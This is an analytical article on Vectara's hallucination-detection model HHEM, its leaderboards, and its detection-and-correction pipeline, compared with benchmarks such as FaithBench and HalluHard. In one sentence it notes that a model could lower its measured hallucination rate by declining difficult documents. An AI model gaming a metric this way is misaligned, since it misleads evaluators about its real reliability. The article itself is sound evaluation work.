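Vectara's *Building verified multimodal training data for semiconductor AI agents* describes a way to train models for this field, though it doesn't link the data to a particular version of Mockingbird. Simulators calculate how a chip's signals change from one clock cycle to the next, and manufacturers' specifications state what each pin does. Vectara used these sources to produce 152,451 examples with known answers in about ten days, using a language model only to put the facts into words. This avoids a weakness of the 2024 tests, because software can check an answer against the simulator's result instead of measuring how closely it resembles a reference text. However, the software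 doesn't check the reasoning that led to the answer.

Vectara now uses fine-tuning for more than teaching a model when to abstain. In a data sheet for its semiconductor product, Vectara says its models learn the terminology and concepts of chip-making in training. Boomerang and Slingshot still do the retrieval. The company also claims running costs up to four times lower, but includes no test to support the figure.

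Customers don't have to use Mockingbird. As of December 2026, Vectara offers a built-in model or a choice of others, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and the whole platform can run on a network with no outside connection. In *LLM selection*, Vectara recommends Mockingbird 2 for RAG and multilingual work, and GPT-4 for technical documentation, which seems to include the bottle factory's manuals.

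Unlike the factory story, Vectara's current examples include figures. Its home page reports that a data storage company's retrieval accuracy rose from 40% to 90%, and that the chip company Broadcom cut the time it spends on failure analysis by 30%. The page doesn't explain how the customers measured either result, or how much of the improvement came from the language model.

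## Where does grounding fall short, by his own account and in tests?

By 2025, Awadallah no longer expected grounding to end hallucination. He told Se that "as long as we're using transformers, hallucinations aren't going away". Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. He expected the best models to level off at about one unsupported answer in 200, and wanted detection software and human reviewers to catch those errors. But in tests, error rates varied widely with the material, and detectors were much less reliable than his plan requires.

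### From chatbots "that don't lie" to a floor of 0.5%

Vectara promised chatbots "that don't lie" when it introduced Grounded Generation in May 2023. But by November, in *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems*, it acknowledged that a model given the right passages might not keep to them. It released the first version of HHEM to check for this, along with a leaderboard of 11 models. GPT-4 included unsupported information in 3.0% of its summaries, GPT-3.5 in 3.5%, and Google's Palm-Chat in 27.2%.

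Awadallah has described faster progress than these figures show. He told Se that grounded hallucination rates were 10–20% when ChatGPT launched and had fallen to about 1%. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, also in 2025, he said the best models of the previous year were at about 5%. But his own company, Vectara, had measured GPT-4 at 3.0% in 2023. Vectara had no leaderboard when ChatGPT launched, so its tables can't be used to check the 10–20% figure.

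He predicts that the rate will stop falling at around 0.5%, because language models are probabilistic and "every now and then there will still be something off". This is a good reason to doubt that the rate will reach zero, but it doesn't explain why progress should stop at 0.5%, since a probability can be arbitrarily small. Random word choice isn't the main problem either, since models still made mistakes in Vectara's original test, which it ran at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable next word. The 0.5% is best understood as his guess from a curve that seemed to be flattening.

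Awadallah considers 0.5% "amazing" for consumer apps, marketing, novels and blog posts, but unacceptable for a medical diagnosis, a legal brief, an investigation that could end in an arrest, or the maintenance of factory equipment. His bottle-factory customer uses Vectara for equipment maintenance, so by his own standard the factory needs more than a well-grounded model.

### What the percentage counts

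HHEM is named after Simon Mark Hughes, who led the development of the original model. To rank a language model, Vectara has it summarise a set of documents using only the facts in each one, and counts every summary to which HHEM gives a score below 0.5 as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is

number of summaries scoring below 0.5 / number of summaries written.

Refusals don't count, so a model could lower its rate by declining the difficult documents. Vectara therefore also publishes how often each model answers.

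Awadallah misstated the meaning of the leaderboard's hallucination rate on the podcast. He said a 5% rate meant that "1 out of every 20 tokens" might be wrong, but it means that one summary in 20 contains something unsupported, which may be a single word. If each token in an 80-word summary (about 107 tokens) had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a summary with no errors would be 0.95¹⁰⁷, or 0.4%, and the leaderboard would show a hallucination rate of over 99%.

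Counting whole summaries also means the rate should rise with text length. Awadallah suggested to Se that people could live with software flagging a sentence in a 20-page report if this happened only 0.5% of the time. Twenty pages are about 8,000 words, or 100 summaries of 80 words. If each stretch of 80 words independently had a 0.5% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the report would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%.

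### A new detector, then a harder test

Vectara later replaced the detector behind its leaderboard. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the new version detects hallucinations better than GPT-4. Some scores changed substantially. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Claude 2 has a hallucination rate of 17.4%, up from 8.5% in 2023, while GPT-3.5's rate has fallen from 3.5% to 1.9%. Each model's average summary length is the same in both editions, to a tenth of a word. Vectara therefore almost certainly rescored the same summaries, which would mean the new detector alone caused these changes.

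The best models in the August 2025 edition were close to Awadallah's floor. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B had a rate of 0.6% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.7%. But the test used at most 1,000 documents, mostly news articles, with a median length of about 217 words. A model that makes 8 errors in 1,000 summaries could have a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.6%, so even with a perfect detector, the test was too small to tell a rate of 0.5% from 0.8%.

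In late 2025 Vectara introduced a new leaderboard with over 7,700 articles, because the top models' scores on the old one had become close together. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex. One example, from a processor's reference manual, explains which pins determine how the device starts up. This is close to the material that Vectara's semiconductor customers work with.

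| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate on the new test. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with article length.

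Such capable models may have done badly because they are built to reason, and so may infer things or use their own knowledge even though the new prompt tells them not to. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that results on tests of this kind also depend on how well a model follows instructions. A true remark that isn't in the article counts as a hallucination here, though many readers wouldn't mind it.

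In the new results, the best model's rate was near Awadallah's forecast floor of 0.5% on short news stories, but the best rate on the harder set was more than six times that. The floor therefore means little unless he specifies which documents it applies to. Future models may do better, so the results don't disprove his forecast.

### How well do detectors agree with people?

Every figure on the leaderboard depends on HHEM's output. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared HHEM and other detectors with human labels. Most of the team worked at Vectara, so their criticism of the company's detector deserves some weight.

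Tamber and colleagues' hardest test was FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten language models. Human annotators marked unsupported content as "benign" if it was true but missing from the article, "questionable" if they couldn't decide, and "unwanted" otherwise. The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so random guessing scores about 50%.

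The open version of HHEM-2.1 scored 52.6% on whole summaries and 66.7% when another model first split them into separate claims. The best existing method, a prompt for OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8%. FaithBench is unfair to HHEM because its makers chose articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. On three other datasets, the open version scored between 64% and 77% on whole summaries, which is strong for such a small model but still far from reliable. Vectara's commercial version may do better.

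Tamber and colleagues also built a better judge, FaithJudge. To judge a summary, it shows a language model the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the human annotators' labels for them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the ranking from human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, compared with 6 for FaithJudge.

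FaithJudge needs human labels for other answers about the same document. People can label answers for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but a company can't do this for each new customer question.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse under FaithJudge than on the old leaderboard, with errors in 10.2% of its responses, but the test set was harder. The model failed on 21 of 72 FaithBench articles but on only 1 of 139 tasks (about 0.7%) that involved answering a question from supplied passages. Question answering is closer to what Vectara sells. The result on those tasks is some of the better evidence for Awadallah's claim that good models rarely stray from good sources, although FaithJudge tends to miss hallucinations.

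### Detection, correction and human review

Awadallah calls the software that monitors a model's output a "guardian agent". As he described it to Se, an answer that passes the detector goes straight to the customer. The system sends a suspect answer to Vectara's Hallucination Corrector, a model that tries to repair it, and a person reviews the answer only if the repair fails.

Suppose 8 of a system's 1,000 answers contain something unsupported, the 0.8% rate that Awadallah quotes for good models. On FaithBench, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). The table applies FaithJudge's rates to the 1,000 answers, alongside those of a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of an answer.

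| | FaithJudge's rates | Imaginary better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Errors missed | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 132 | 10 |
| Answers flagged | 138 | 17 |

At FaithJudge's rates, 1.5 errors get through among the 862 answers that pass, a rate of 0.17%, which is well below Awadallah's floor. But the system flags almost 14% of all answers, and only about one in 21 flagged answers is wrong. People who had to check them all would soon get used to approving whatever they were shown. FaithBench is deliberately difficult, so a detector should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers. Even so, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 7 in 1,000 sound answers to keep false alarms below the number of real errors caught.

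The corrector is supposed to spare people most of this work. It could also damage some of the 132 sound answers, for example by deleting a correct safety warning that the detector failed to match to its source. Awadallah didn't explain how the system checks whether a repair has succeeded. If it uses the same detector, the check may not reveal the detector's mistakes. Errors that the detector misses never reach the corrector or the reviewer.

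Vectara reports a 0.9% hallucination rate for Mockingbird-2-Echo, which includes a correction step, but that figure doesn't show how well correction works. HHEM produced that score too, and the August 2025 leaderboard has no entry for Mockingbird 2 without correction for comparison.

Awadallah acknowledged another gap in 2025, when he told Se that Vectara's detection worked mainly on text and that checking answers against tables and diagrams was the next big step. With a diagram, he said, software has to understand the visual structure as well as read the words. The bottle factory had loaded diagrams into the system, so at that time Vectara might not have been able to reliably check a repair step taken from one.

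### Errors that a consistency check can't see

HHEM would probably give a high score to an answer that faithfully repeats a bad passage, such as the Reddit joke about gluing cheese to a pizza. Awadallah said on The Stack Overflow Podcast that the joke had received about 30,000 upvotes, and that Google's AI treated the votes as a sign that the joke was correct.

Later in the same conversation, he suggested that a shop could rank a review with 30,000 votes above one with two, "unless it's a sarcastic review". A rule that counts votes would have put the glue joke first, and the software would have to detect sarcasm to apply that exception.

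Awadallah said that "data is a mess everywhere", and that company archives contain duplicates and wrong versions. He expects companies to clean up their sources as they use these systems, but said that this would take a very long time. Until then, he relies on ranking rules to put the better documents first. He also predicted that people will eventually trust AI without seeing its sources, which he called a matter of when, not if. Without those sources, readers couldn't find bad documents in the way he expects them to.

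When retrieval fails, the resulting answer can look just like a good one. If the search for the bottle factory's fault code E-217 returns the page for E-271, the model may accurately describe the repair for E-271, with a working citation. The detector compares the answer with that page, so it doesn't flag the error. The leaderboard can't measure this risk because Vectara gives each model the right document.

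### Tests on the open web

Awadallah distinguishes Vectara's task of answering from one organisation's documents from checking facts against the whole internet, which he called "a really hard unsolved problem". Fan and colleagues measured how hard this was for the leading models of late 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of AI legal research tools. Another language model asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. The judging software then opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks a sample of claims against the full text. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the software instead looks for invented packages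 and functions, and scores each response as a whole.

Web search helped a great deal but left many errors. It cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated slightly more often with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

The results for research questions show what search did and didn't fix:

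| Model | Citation wrong or invented | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search largely stopped the models from inventing references, but they still attached real papers to claims the papers didn't support. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss this. Part of the cause was that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have been working from a summary or an abstract. A company that has indexed the full text of its own manuals avoids this access problem.

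Models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers later in the conversation, apparently because they treated those answers as sources. Vectara's leaderboard can't detect this either, because each summary comes from a single request.

HalluHard's rates aren't comparable with Vectara's because its questions are chosen to be difficult and, outside programming, it counts individual claims, whereas Vectara counts whole summaries. HalluHard's judging software agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. That difference is far too small to explain a 30% failure rate.

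Google's FACTS benchmark also found large gaps in models' factual accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists grounding scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same models scored between 73% and 84% on a separate set of questions with web search. Opus scored only 30.6% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, which supports Awadallah's view that parametric knowledge is a poor source of facts.

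Newer models do well at a narrower task that matters to Awadallah, admitting that a document doesn't contain the answer. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would invent figures when asked for ones that were absent from very long texts. In the results updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented one. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Because the test has 204 questions, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, three times the rate that Awadallah considers too high for repairing a machine.
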